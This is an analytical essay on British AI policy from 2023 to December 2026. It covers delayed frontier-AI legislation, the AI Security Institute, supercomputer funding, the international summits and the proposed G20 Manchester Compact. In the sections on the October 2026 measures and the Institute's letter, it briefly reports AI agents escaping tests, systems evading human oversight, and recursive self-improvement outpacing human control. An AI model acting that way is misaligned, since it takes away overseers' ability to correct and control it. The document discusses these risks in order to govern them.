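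### The February 2024 consultation response

The UK government published its response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, after ministers had promised it by the end of 2023. For most uses of AI, the government kept to its plan of working through existing regulators, and it gave them £10 million to build their skills. In March 2023 ministers had called specific action on the most capable general-purpose models premature, but they now expected that every country would eventually want binding rules for the developers of such models.

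Ministers explained the problem with an invented example. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British software company built on a foreign developer's large model. The developer trained the model on biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified woman. If she brings a discrimination claim, the law will probably hold the accountancy firm responsible, and perhaps in limited cases the software company. The developer, which was best placed to prevent the bias, may escape liability. Ministers admitted that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against such developers.

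Ministers also admitted that voluntary commitments had limits. Companies were competing hard to release better models, their commercial interests might not match the public's, and voluntary commitments would be harder to manage if more firms entered the market. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* (2024) noted that this was the first time the government had recognised that such commitments might not be enough. Computer Weekly slightly overstated this by reporting that ministers thought voluntary measures would "likely" fall short of the risk, when they had written only that the measures could.

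Any new law would apply to a small number of developers. Ministers suggested choosing them by both the computing power used to train a model and tests of its abilities in risky subjects. Each measure partly makes up for the other's weakness. Officials can estimate computing power before training begins, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Tests measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Ministers therefore wanted thresholds that they could change quickly.

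The possible duties included openness about training data, risk management, rules on how companies govern themselves, and action against misuse and bias. Ministers even asked at what stage it might be necessary to pause a model's development. They did not choose between these ideas, but they did say when they would consider legislating:

1. Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks.
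2. Ministers were not confident enough that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively.
3. Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
4. A law would reduce the risks significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

These conditions are sensible but very hard to check, because they contain no date or measurable level of danger, and only ministers could decide whether events had met them. Ministers had already come close to accepting that the third was met when they described the regulators' difficulties. The second was in doubt by April 2024 because of the dispute over the Institute's access to new models. The government did not announce a bill.

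### The critics and the government's answers

In August 2023, before the summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, to call for a "tightly-focussed" AI bill in the next parliamentary session. Computer Weekly reported that the MPs feared that if Britain passed nothing for three years, laws such as the EU's AI Act would become the standard everyone followed and would be hard to displace. The government's reply in November repeated Sunak's argument.

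The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, was more worried about the ordinary uses that the white paper was supposed to cover. In *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023, it argued that regulators covered large parts of the economy, including recruitment, only partly or not at all. It wanted a legal duty on regulators and compulsory reporting by developers of the largest models.

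Sarah Munby, the senior civil servant in Donelan's department, gave MPs a more reassuring account that December. She said regulators typically already had the basic powers they needed, and that some had decided, as they learned more, that they did not need new ones. This may be true of an office that enforces data protection law, but it is hard to reconcile with the February response, in which ministers used the Ada Lovelace Institute's diagram of the AI supply chain to show where the gap lay.

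Four days before the consultation response, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which criticised ministers for moving too far towards a narrow idea of AI safety and neglecting commercial opportunities. The committee thought fears of a threat to all human life were exaggerated. But it also called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. It judged a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, unlikely within three years but not impossible, and noted that nobody had agreed what the warning signs would be.

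This position is more consistent than it looks, because someone can doubt that AI will wipe out humanity and still want officials to check whether a new model helps terrorists. The peers used two motoring laws to show how hard it is to time regulation. From 1865 Britain required someone to carry a red flag in front of a motor vehicle, a rule that soon looked absurd. But drivers did not have to wear seat belts until 1983, almost a century after seat belts were invented.

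In her April reply, Donelan (2024) agreed that voluntary measures would not be enough for ever, but thought it too early for a new Act aimed solely at large language models. She promised an update by the end of the year on possible duties for developers. Also in April, the Financial Times reported that officials had begun to draft a law that would probably limit how companies made such models.

The peers had also warned of regulatory capture. Donelan replied that researchers joining the Institute had to declare conflicts of interest. Baroness Stowell (2024), who chaired the Lords committee, welcomed the work on safety tests but wanted stronger protection than declarations, because the government increasingly depended on outside experts to write its policies and standards. Her concern was reasonable, given how much the government relied on the companies' goodwill.

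In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill without waiting for his own party's ministers. It was a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support. It would have put principles like those in the white paper into law, created an AI Authority to look for gaps between regulators, and required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an officer responsible for it. Jonathan Berry, the AI minister, argued that it was too soon to legislate. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament closed for the election. It would have helped the job applicant in the government's example more than the Institute, because it gave officials no right to test a model before release.

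The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) on 28 May, two days before Parliament dissolved. The MPs were milder than the peers. They accepted that Britain was entitled to its own approach, and said the next government should be ready to legislate if that approach proved insufficient. They wanted ministers to publish the test results, computing power or other measures that would trigger a decision, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether events had met them. This was probably the most useful proposal anyone made, because ministers could have continued to wait while showing others what they were waiting for.

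The MPs were also unimpressed by the £10 million for regulators. An equal split among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans would have given each about £700,000, or 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain.

### The European and American rules

The EU and the United States both put legal duties on developers of the largest models while Britain was still considering whether to.

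| | EU AI Act | US executive order of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A law that applies in every member state | An instruction from the president, using existing powers |
| Models under the main duties | Normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| What developers must do | Test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Report training plans and share safety test results with the government |
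| Position in December 2026 | In force, with some duties for other AI systems postponed | Revoked in January 2025 |

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee saw drawbacks in both the EU's Act and the American order. It said the Act could be criticised as prescriptive and might be applied unevenly from country to country. It said the order placed requirements only on federal bodies and otherwise relied on voluntary promises. This was not quite right, because Joe Biden had used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report on their largest models. The British government had mentioned these compulsory reports in its February response.

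The order also undermines Sunak's main argument. American officials did not claim to understand the next models any better than British officials did. They asked for information first and left defining a safe model for later. But the order depended entirely on the president, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Even so, by October 2026 Trump's task force was demanding reports of security incidents.

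The EU's experience also supports Sunak's position. The European Commission proposed its Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Donelan had told MPs that some member states feared the law would stifle innovation, and that the EU's new AI Office would need two or three years to become fully working. A later delay supports her point about the difficulty. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, in July 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

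However, the duties on developers of general-purpose models, the companies Sunak had warned about, began to apply in August 2025. The Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses, with both powers due to start in August 2026. Britain's Institute had far more experience of testing models but no comparable right of access. The EU's example suggests that Sunak was right to be wary of a long law covering every kind of AI, but could still have passed a short one covering the few companies at the frontier.

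### What Britain gained and lost by waiting

Supporters of Sunak's approach could say that companies cooperated with Britain because it did not threaten them. Some evidence supports this. Donelan wrote in February 2024 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the government's plans, and Sunak said before the summit that the companies had already given Britain "privileged access" to their models. Legislation could also irritate technology firms, as the Online Safety Bill had.

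But companies usually approve of not being regulated, so their support is weak evidence that the policy was wise. They also cooperated with governments that did regulate them. Executives came to Bletchley two days after Biden signed his order, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements with the American institute while the order was in force. Britain is a smaller market than the United States, so it had more reason to fear putting companies off, but a simple duty to report new models would hardly have made them leave London.

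The approach probably made even less difference to other governments. China and Brazil had no reason to care whether Britain had an AI law, since the Declaration did not require one. The EU agreed to the text while finishing its own law. Britain's lack of rules may have helped it look neutral between the European and American approaches, though nobody involved in the talks seems to have given this as a reason for agreeing.

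The drawback of not legislating became clear in spring 2024, when companies were reportedly slow to give the Institute their new models. The Commons committee called this "a major concern" if the reports were accurate. Ministers could ask again or threaten to legislate, but companies had little reason to take a threat seriously because ministers had already ruled out a bill for that session and had published no draft. Ministers could have drafted a short bill on access and promised not to introduce it as long as companies kept their word, which would have been consistent with everything Sunak said about not rushing.

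Donelan had promised an update on duties for developers by the end of 2024. Before then, Sunak called an election for 4 July and lost to Labour, which had promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models.

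## The Starmer government's inheritance, July 2024 to July 2026

### What Labour took over and what it had promised

Keir Starmer became prime minister on 5 July 2024 and appointed Peter Kyle technology secretary. Kyle took over an Institute that was eight months old, a scientific report whose interim edition had come out seven weeks earlier, and a series of summits due to continue in Paris. Singer wrote in October that all three had caught on abroad, so Labour had little reason to abandon them. Sunak's ministers had also left plans for new public supercomputers, though Labour said they had not fully funded them.

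Labour had promised to go further than Sunak. On the last day of the Bletchley summit Kyle, then in opposition, said a Labour government would urgently bring in binding rules. Companies would have to report before training models above a certain capability level and carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). Kyle called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of dangers to their whole way of life but declined to act quickly.

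Kyle later promised to put the Institute on "a statutory footing" and to legally require the leading laboratories to release their safety data, Transformer reported the day after the election. The manifesto was less detailed, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

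These promises addressed Sunak's reliance on the companies' goodwill, but "statutory footing" was vague. An Act of Parliament could simply have made the Institute harder for a later minister to close, or it could have given it a right to see unreleased models. Only a right of access would have helped that spring, when companies were reportedly slow to hand their models over.

### The AI bill that never came

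Labour's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, included more than 35 bills but none on AI, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). The King said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In the previous sentence, on workers' rights, he had said they "will legislate", according to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024). The difference was probably deliberate. Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the government pulled an AI bill from the speech at the last minute without explaining why.

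Ministers then missed one expected date after another. People following the bill had heard that a draft would be ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Early in 2025, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. By its first anniversary, the government had not even opened a consultation, and City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* described "a year of drift". PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* reports that when a parliamentarian asked for the date of a consultation on frontier AI, the department gave no date, only a general statement about well-designed regulation.

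Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. On 3 December Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, pressed her for a yes or no on an AI bill. Kendall said she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" and not "a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no," according to the committee's transcript, *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025).

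Kendall's answer was slightly evasive, because the manifesto had promised a narrow bill for a handful of companies, not an all-encompassing one. She may have been thinking of the broader law Kyle had since considered, which would also have dealt with copyright, but she could have dropped the additions and kept the original bill.

Ministers planned to use the Online Safety Act against harm from AI, amend a crime bill to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and keep the Institute going, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which drew on reporting by Politico. Kendall told Onwurah's committee that the Online Safety Act did not cover every AI chatbot, and that she would legislate to close the gap if necessary. These measures are useful against harmful products, but they would not require a developer to tell the government about a dangerous new model or to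 let the Institute test it.

The second King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained 37 bills and no plans for further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Its main measure for AI companies was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would give a legal basis to "sandboxes", where businesses can try out new products while regulators temporarily relax the rules.

The reported wish to please Trump explains only part of this. It can't explain the first delay, since Joe Biden was still president in July 2024 and the American election was almost four months away. It fits early 2025 better, because the new vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe that February. But Labour was willing to annoy Washington over other technology laws. It kept the tax on digital services, and in June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media despite American pressure,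 as Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) points out. The American embassy warned that the ban would burden American firms.

Public opinion was not an obvious obstacle either. Polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, summarised in the same Influence update, found strong support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. A simpler explanation is that ministers had come to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth. In December Kendall gave MPs three priorities, which did not include the dangers that had taken up Bletchley's first day: first growth, then better public services, and third, children's online safety together with skills for work.

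### The £1.3 billion of computing projects

In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a network of computers for British researchers. The Herald reported that Labour kept the network's earlier £300 million, which officials had already distributed.

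| Project | Conservative promise | Labour's decision in August 2024 | Labour's announcement in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource, first stage | £300 million, on the summit's opening day | Keep | Opening soon |
| AI Research Resource, expansion | £500 million, three weeks after the summit | Shelve | £1 billion extra for AI computing |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million, in October 2023 | Shelve | Up to £750 million |

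Labour therefore did not cancel the supercomputers that ministers had promised at Bletchley. On 1 November 2023, Michelle Donelan announced at the summit that funding for the network would triple to £300 million. According to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the money would pay for most of Isambard-AI, a Bristol machine with 5,000 Nvidia chips, and connect it to Dawn, a Cambridge machine with more than 1,000 Intel chips. Officials said the two would have 30 times the capacity of Britain's largest public AI machines. They also promised the AI Safety Institute priority access, which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed the next day.

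Labour shelved the next stage. The previous government had announced the £500 million in its November 2023 autumn statement, to be spent over two years. The university estimated that the Edinburgh machine would be 50 times faster than any computer then in Britain, and had already spent £31 million on a building for it.

The two parties disagreed about whether the money had ever existed. Labour said the Conservatives had announced the projects without putting them in the department's budget. Kyle told a parliamentary committee that November that the Edinburgh computer "did not exist in the first place", as reported in Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The Conservatives answered that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both could be right, since a minister can announce a project before the Treasury has paid for it. But Labour had the stronger argument, because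 an underspend in one year is a poor way to fund an £800 million machine that takes several years to build. Labour could still choose to fund the machine itself, and it did so ten months later.

In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, confirmed up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Starmer had just announced an extra £1 billion to expand the research network at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. The two promises were worth about £450 million more than those Labour had shelved, but were spread over a longer period. The spending review gave AI £2 billion over the four years from 2026–27, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), which lists the Edinburgh computer separately.

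The delay did more harm than the change in price. Construction in Edinburgh began in June 2026, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). Scientists should be able to use the machine from around spring 2028, according to AJ Bell's *UK construction work starts on £750 million national supercomputer*. The experts who reviewed British computing in March 2023 had wanted an exascale computer by 2026. When ministers revived the project, they did not use the word "exascale" and said they still had to decide its size. The first stage was late too. Donelan had expected researchers to be using the network from summer 2024, but a year later the government still said it would open soon.

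### The turn of early 2025

Shortly before the cuts became public, Kyle asked Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, to write a plan for making better use of AI. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations, including much more computing power, zones where companies could build data centres more quickly, and a government unit to support British AI firms. The government accepted the plan and later promised £2 billion to carry it out in full, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. Pinsent Masons reported that this included up to £500 million for the new Sovereign AI Unit, which was meant to help create "national AI champions".

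Clifford had spent the autumn of 2023 persuading governments that the next models might be dangerous. Now his main advice was about how Britain could build and use them. This was a change of emphasis rather than of sides, because he also told ministers to keep supporting and expanding the Institute, and Sunak too had hoped that safety work would attract investment.

Four weeks later the next summit opened in Paris. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) had asked beforehand whether Britain and the EU could lead on AI safety now that Washington was easing its restraints on AI. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused, which made British leadership look less likely.

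Starmer's officials said the statement was not practical or clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. They denied that Britain was following the Americans and noted that it had joined other agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability.

Britain's official reason for not signing has some merit. The French had broadened the summit to cover jobs, the environment and access to AI, while Britain had always wanted the series to concentrate on the most dangerous systems. Many safety researchers also thought the Paris text was weak. But Britain's objection would also apply to the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 Britain had asked China to accept vague wording so that everyone could join the same agreement, yet it did not sign the Paris text, which China did sign.

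The timing also made the denial hard to believe. According to TechRepublic, Vance told the summit that the world needed rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it". A country could object to the statement for very different reasons, but most people would see only that two governments had refused to sign it, and that one of them was Britain, which had founded the summits.

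### The new name and the research agenda

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the Institute's work would not change, although the same announcement set out the new focus and the new team.

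The best way to judge is to compare what the Institute planned to study before and after. Its founding document of November 2023 had four subjects for evaluation:

- abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon
- effects on society, which included manipulation, biased output and damage to democracy
- the security of AI systems and their safeguards
- loss of control

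The Institute's May 2025 research agenda kept most of this but dropped bias. It covered hacking, chemistry and biology, AI systems that act on their own, and ways to control such systems and make them follow human intent. Criminal misuse became a separate subject. The agenda still included effects on society, through research on how AI influences people and how society can cope with the disruption.

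The staff's work after the change supports the same conclusion. They set up the Alignment Project and published their study of political persuasion, a subject that has little to do with security in the ordinary sense. Loss of control remained a priority, and Kyle himself warned at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic", City AM reported.

The renaming therefore changed the work only slightly. It mattered most to people, such as the signatories of the 2023 open letter to Sunak, who had hoped that the Institute would eventually take on discrimination by AI. The summit's narrow scope had never given them much reason for that hope. The new name was also useful because "safety" had become an unpopular word in Washington and the Institute needed access to American models.

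### Washington, Delhi and the middle powers

Labour first tried to secure that access and American money by staying close to the United States. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement to cooperate on AI and other technologies. Ministers presented it alongside £150 billion of promised investment. By July 2026 the deal was reportedly "on ice", according to Chatham House, which suggested it might prove a high-water mark. The United States had also temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the agreement had not guaranteed Britain the newest models.

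In her first speech on AI, in January 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, talked mostly about competition. She described "a race for the future" that the government meant to win for Britain (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*). The next international summit, held in New Delhi that February, suited this approach. India called it the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit, and devoted much of it to development and wider access to the technology. This time Britain endorsed the closing declaration, as did the United States and China. Labour evidently did not object to all broad statements, but it is harder to say whether it preferred the Indian text to the French one or felt freer to sign because the United States had.

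Kendall announced a more distinctive policy on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she argued that Britain should work more closely with other "middle powers", countries that have real strengths in AI but cannot match the United States or China. She named Germany, France, Canada and Japan among Britain's existing partners. She said that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier.

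Kendall argued that a country is safer if others also depend on it, though she did not propose that Britain make everything itself. An American company or government would hesitate to cut off a partner that supplied something it needed, so Britain had to become "indispensable" in a few parts of the industry. The Sovereign AI Unit would invest in British companies, and a new plan would support firms designing AI chips. The chip market was expected to reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, and Kendall calculated that a 5 per cent share would then bring in $50 billion.

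Her best example of British strength was Arm, whose designs are in almost every smartphone. But Arm has belonged mostly to the Japanese group SoftBank since 2016, much as DeepMind belongs to Google, so Britain has already invented one indispensable technology and lost control of the company behind it. Kendall's fund was meant to prevent this from happening again. Its £500 million could help small firms, but it is tiny compared with what the largest American companies spend on data centres.

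Kendall wanted Britain and other middle powers to invest together where they had an advantage, on the model of a group of 13 countries that already cooperates on quantum technology, and to work together on AI security. She promised that Britain would use a July meeting of the international network of institutes, which it chairs, to publish best practice on evaluating models. This was her most concrete promise to other governments, and it relied on the body that Sunak had founded. She told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the Institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model that month, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

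PoliticsHome called the speech a step change. It was more realistic about Britain's position than Labour had been before, since Kendall admitted that dependence on a few foreign companies was a problem. But it contained no new duties for those companies, and she said that a pause in AI development, as some in Parliament had called for, would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. The Institute impressed other middle powers because it could test American models early, but Kendall did not discuss the American government's power to stop that. Emily Darlington, a Labour member of the Commons technology committee, told PoliticsHome that it was "not clear" whether American companies could act independently of their government.

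### Whether Labour kept Bletchley going

Critics can argue that Labour kept the institutions of Bletchley but dropped the ambition. Sunak had presented testing as preparation for rules. Labour criticised him for waiting and promised to introduce the rules, but then waited longer than he had. It also declined to sign the first major summit statement issued after it took office. In July 2026, when Onwurah asked Kendall for her most significant achievements, Kendall named support for British AI companies, the social media ban and her work for women in science and technology, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). She did not mention the Institute or any law on frontier AI.

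That last piece of evidence is fairly weak, because Onwurah had asked about Kendall's own time in office, which began when the Institute was nearly two years old. Kendall had also said in April that she was "extremely proud" of the Institute.

The more generous view is that Labour made the summit's work last. New governments often close their predecessors' favourite projects, and this was among those most closely associated with Sunak. Labour instead gave the Institute four years of funding and kept providing staff for Yoshua Bengio's report. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, credit governments of both parties with building British expertise over three years. They write that the Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models that year. Chatham House thought it gave Britain "international standing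 that capital cannot buy".

The generous view is right about the Institute and the scientific report. The Institute has survived changes of government, name and technology secretary, which makes it much more secure than a body that depends on a single prime minister. But the same view is hard to apply to regulation, because Labour had a large majority and nearly two years in its first parliamentary session and did not publish even a draft of the bill it had promised.

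Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham took office on 20 July. Burnham inherited an Institute that had funding until 2030 and far more experience than when Labour came to power in 2024, but still had no legal powers over AI developers.

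## The Burnham government's new attempt at a global agreement, July to December 2026

Andy Burnham, who was not a campaigner on AI safety when he took office in July, told reporters in September that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger", according to Stanciuc. AJ Bell reported that earlier that month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would threaten the survival of humanity within ten years.

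Burnham gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Narayan's job covers the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider work. It is separate from the 2023 taskforce, which became the Institute.

### The choice of the G20

Just before the UN General Assembly in New York, Burnham announced his main idea, which was for Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, which together produce 85 per cent of the world's economic output. Its leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham said governments should make the biggest decisions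 about AI rather than leave them to technology companies, Koopman reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026).

One clear advantage of the G20 over the meetings that began at Bletchley is that presidents and prime ministers usually attend it. Sunak persuaded only one other G7 head of government to come to his summit. The AI summits in Paris and Delhi had also shifted their focus away from dangerous systems, and Britain no longer controlled their agenda.

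It was less clear what Burnham wanted the G20 to agree to. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### The measures of 12 October

Four days later ministers announced measures for Britain itself, which the Cabinet Office described in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most definite was to extend the work of two pilots, in which officials had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems.

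Most of the other measures were promises to look into something. Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. They would study how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, such as when an agent escapes from a test but staff stop it before it does any damage. The Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also promised to support AI verification, which means checking a company's claims about how it built and tested a system.

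In a speech that day, Narayan compared the Institute with the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but Britain's more than 100 technical experts in 2026, unlike the factory inspectors, had no law that let them inspect the companies. Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he had no power to stop them.

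### The Institute's letter of 29 November

The Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November, and the government published it the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that these techniques would work for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

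Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains how this could happen. AI agents at the leading companies already write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas. Better models can do more of this research, which in turn produces better models. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue, so the loop is not yet complete. But the directors wrote that the prospect of completing it "has come a lot closer in recent months".

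The danger comes partly from speed. Suppose a company needs six months to build a new model and outside testers need six weeks to examine it. If AI cuts the six months to six weeks and the testers get no faster, they will finish with one model just as the next arrives, with no time to design new tests or safeguards. Each generation would also increasingly shape the next, so an unnoticed flaw in one model might carry over to its successors. The Institute acknowledged that progress could slow down, for instance because experiments need a lot of computing power however quickly an AI system thinks of them.

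### Burnham's evidence to the Liaison Committee

Burnham presented these findings on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He quoted his advisers' uncertainty but went a little further than they had, telling the MPs that "we're at the tipping point" where AI could start to cause significant harm, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His office said more cautiously that the world was approaching a tipping point.

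He also said that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, forcing some services offline the week before. His office described the use of AI as a suspicion based on the attack's speed and nature, since investigators had not finished. He said Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and ordered a review of every department's defences. The attacks are a good reason to improve those defences, but they are cases of people misusing AI and are not evidence of self-improving AI.

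Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees can settle disagreements between departments on behalf of the whole cabinet, which might reduce the kind of indecision reported in October.

Over the weekend Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023, before he announced his summit. Burnham also had advice from the government's own scientists, who had spent three years testing the companies' models. People who suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound impressive have less reason to suspect the government's scientists.

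### The Manchester Compact compared with the Declaration

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the guardrails, which address many of the same issues as the Declaration.

| Subject | The Declaration, 2023 | The proposed Compact, 2026 | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
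| Human control | Governments recognised loss of control as a source of serious risk | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | A result to achieve as well as a risk to study |
| Disclosure | Governments encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities | Developers share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly | Incident reports, and a clear mention of the public |
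| Independent checking | Developers of the most powerful systems had a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Checks by outsiders |
| Public benefit | Governments hoped for uses in health, education, food and clean energy, and for help to developing countries | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | Very little |

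The guardrail on human control is the most ambitious. In 2023 governments agreed only to a vague phrase about "unintended issues of control". Burnham wants them to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". But the Institute had just told him that nobody has reliable evidence that today's methods will control much more capable systems. Unless researchers find better methods in time, somebody will have to hold back systems that people cannot control. The guardrails include no such limit, so a country could agree to the one on human control and let its companies carry on as before.

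Disclosure looks easier to achieve, because the EU and the United States already require developers to report some incidents. A G20 agreement could extend this requirement to countries without one, and it would be fairly easy to see whether a government had introduced it.

Independent checking is new for countries such as China, India and Brazil, but ten countries and the EU had already accepted outside evaluation in the separate testing statement at Bletchley. That statement covered tests both before and after release, whereas Burnham's guardrail does not specify when the checks happen or who chooses the experts. This gap is important after that autumn's dispute over withheld models, because the American government could accept the principle and then decide that only American experts may look at American models.

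The Declaration went further on public benefit by including support for developing countries, which Burnham's fourth guardrail does not mention. He will probably have to add something similar to win over India, Indonesia, Brazil and the African Union.

The guardrails also share most of the Declaration's weaknesses, since they set no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. The Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 summit, in Miami. If those standards define an incident and set the number of days a developer has to report one, compliance with the Compact could become much easier to check than compliance with the Declaration.

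### Promises on law and money

Burnham has not promised an AI bill. He told the Liaison Committee that countries should agree common principles before Britain legislates further, and his government has set no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2 December 2026).

The government has promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not clearly cover government departments, even after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and ministers have offered only an amendment that commits them to review the question. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with AI. It protects the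 possible victims of an attack, whereas the 2024 manifesto had promised rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

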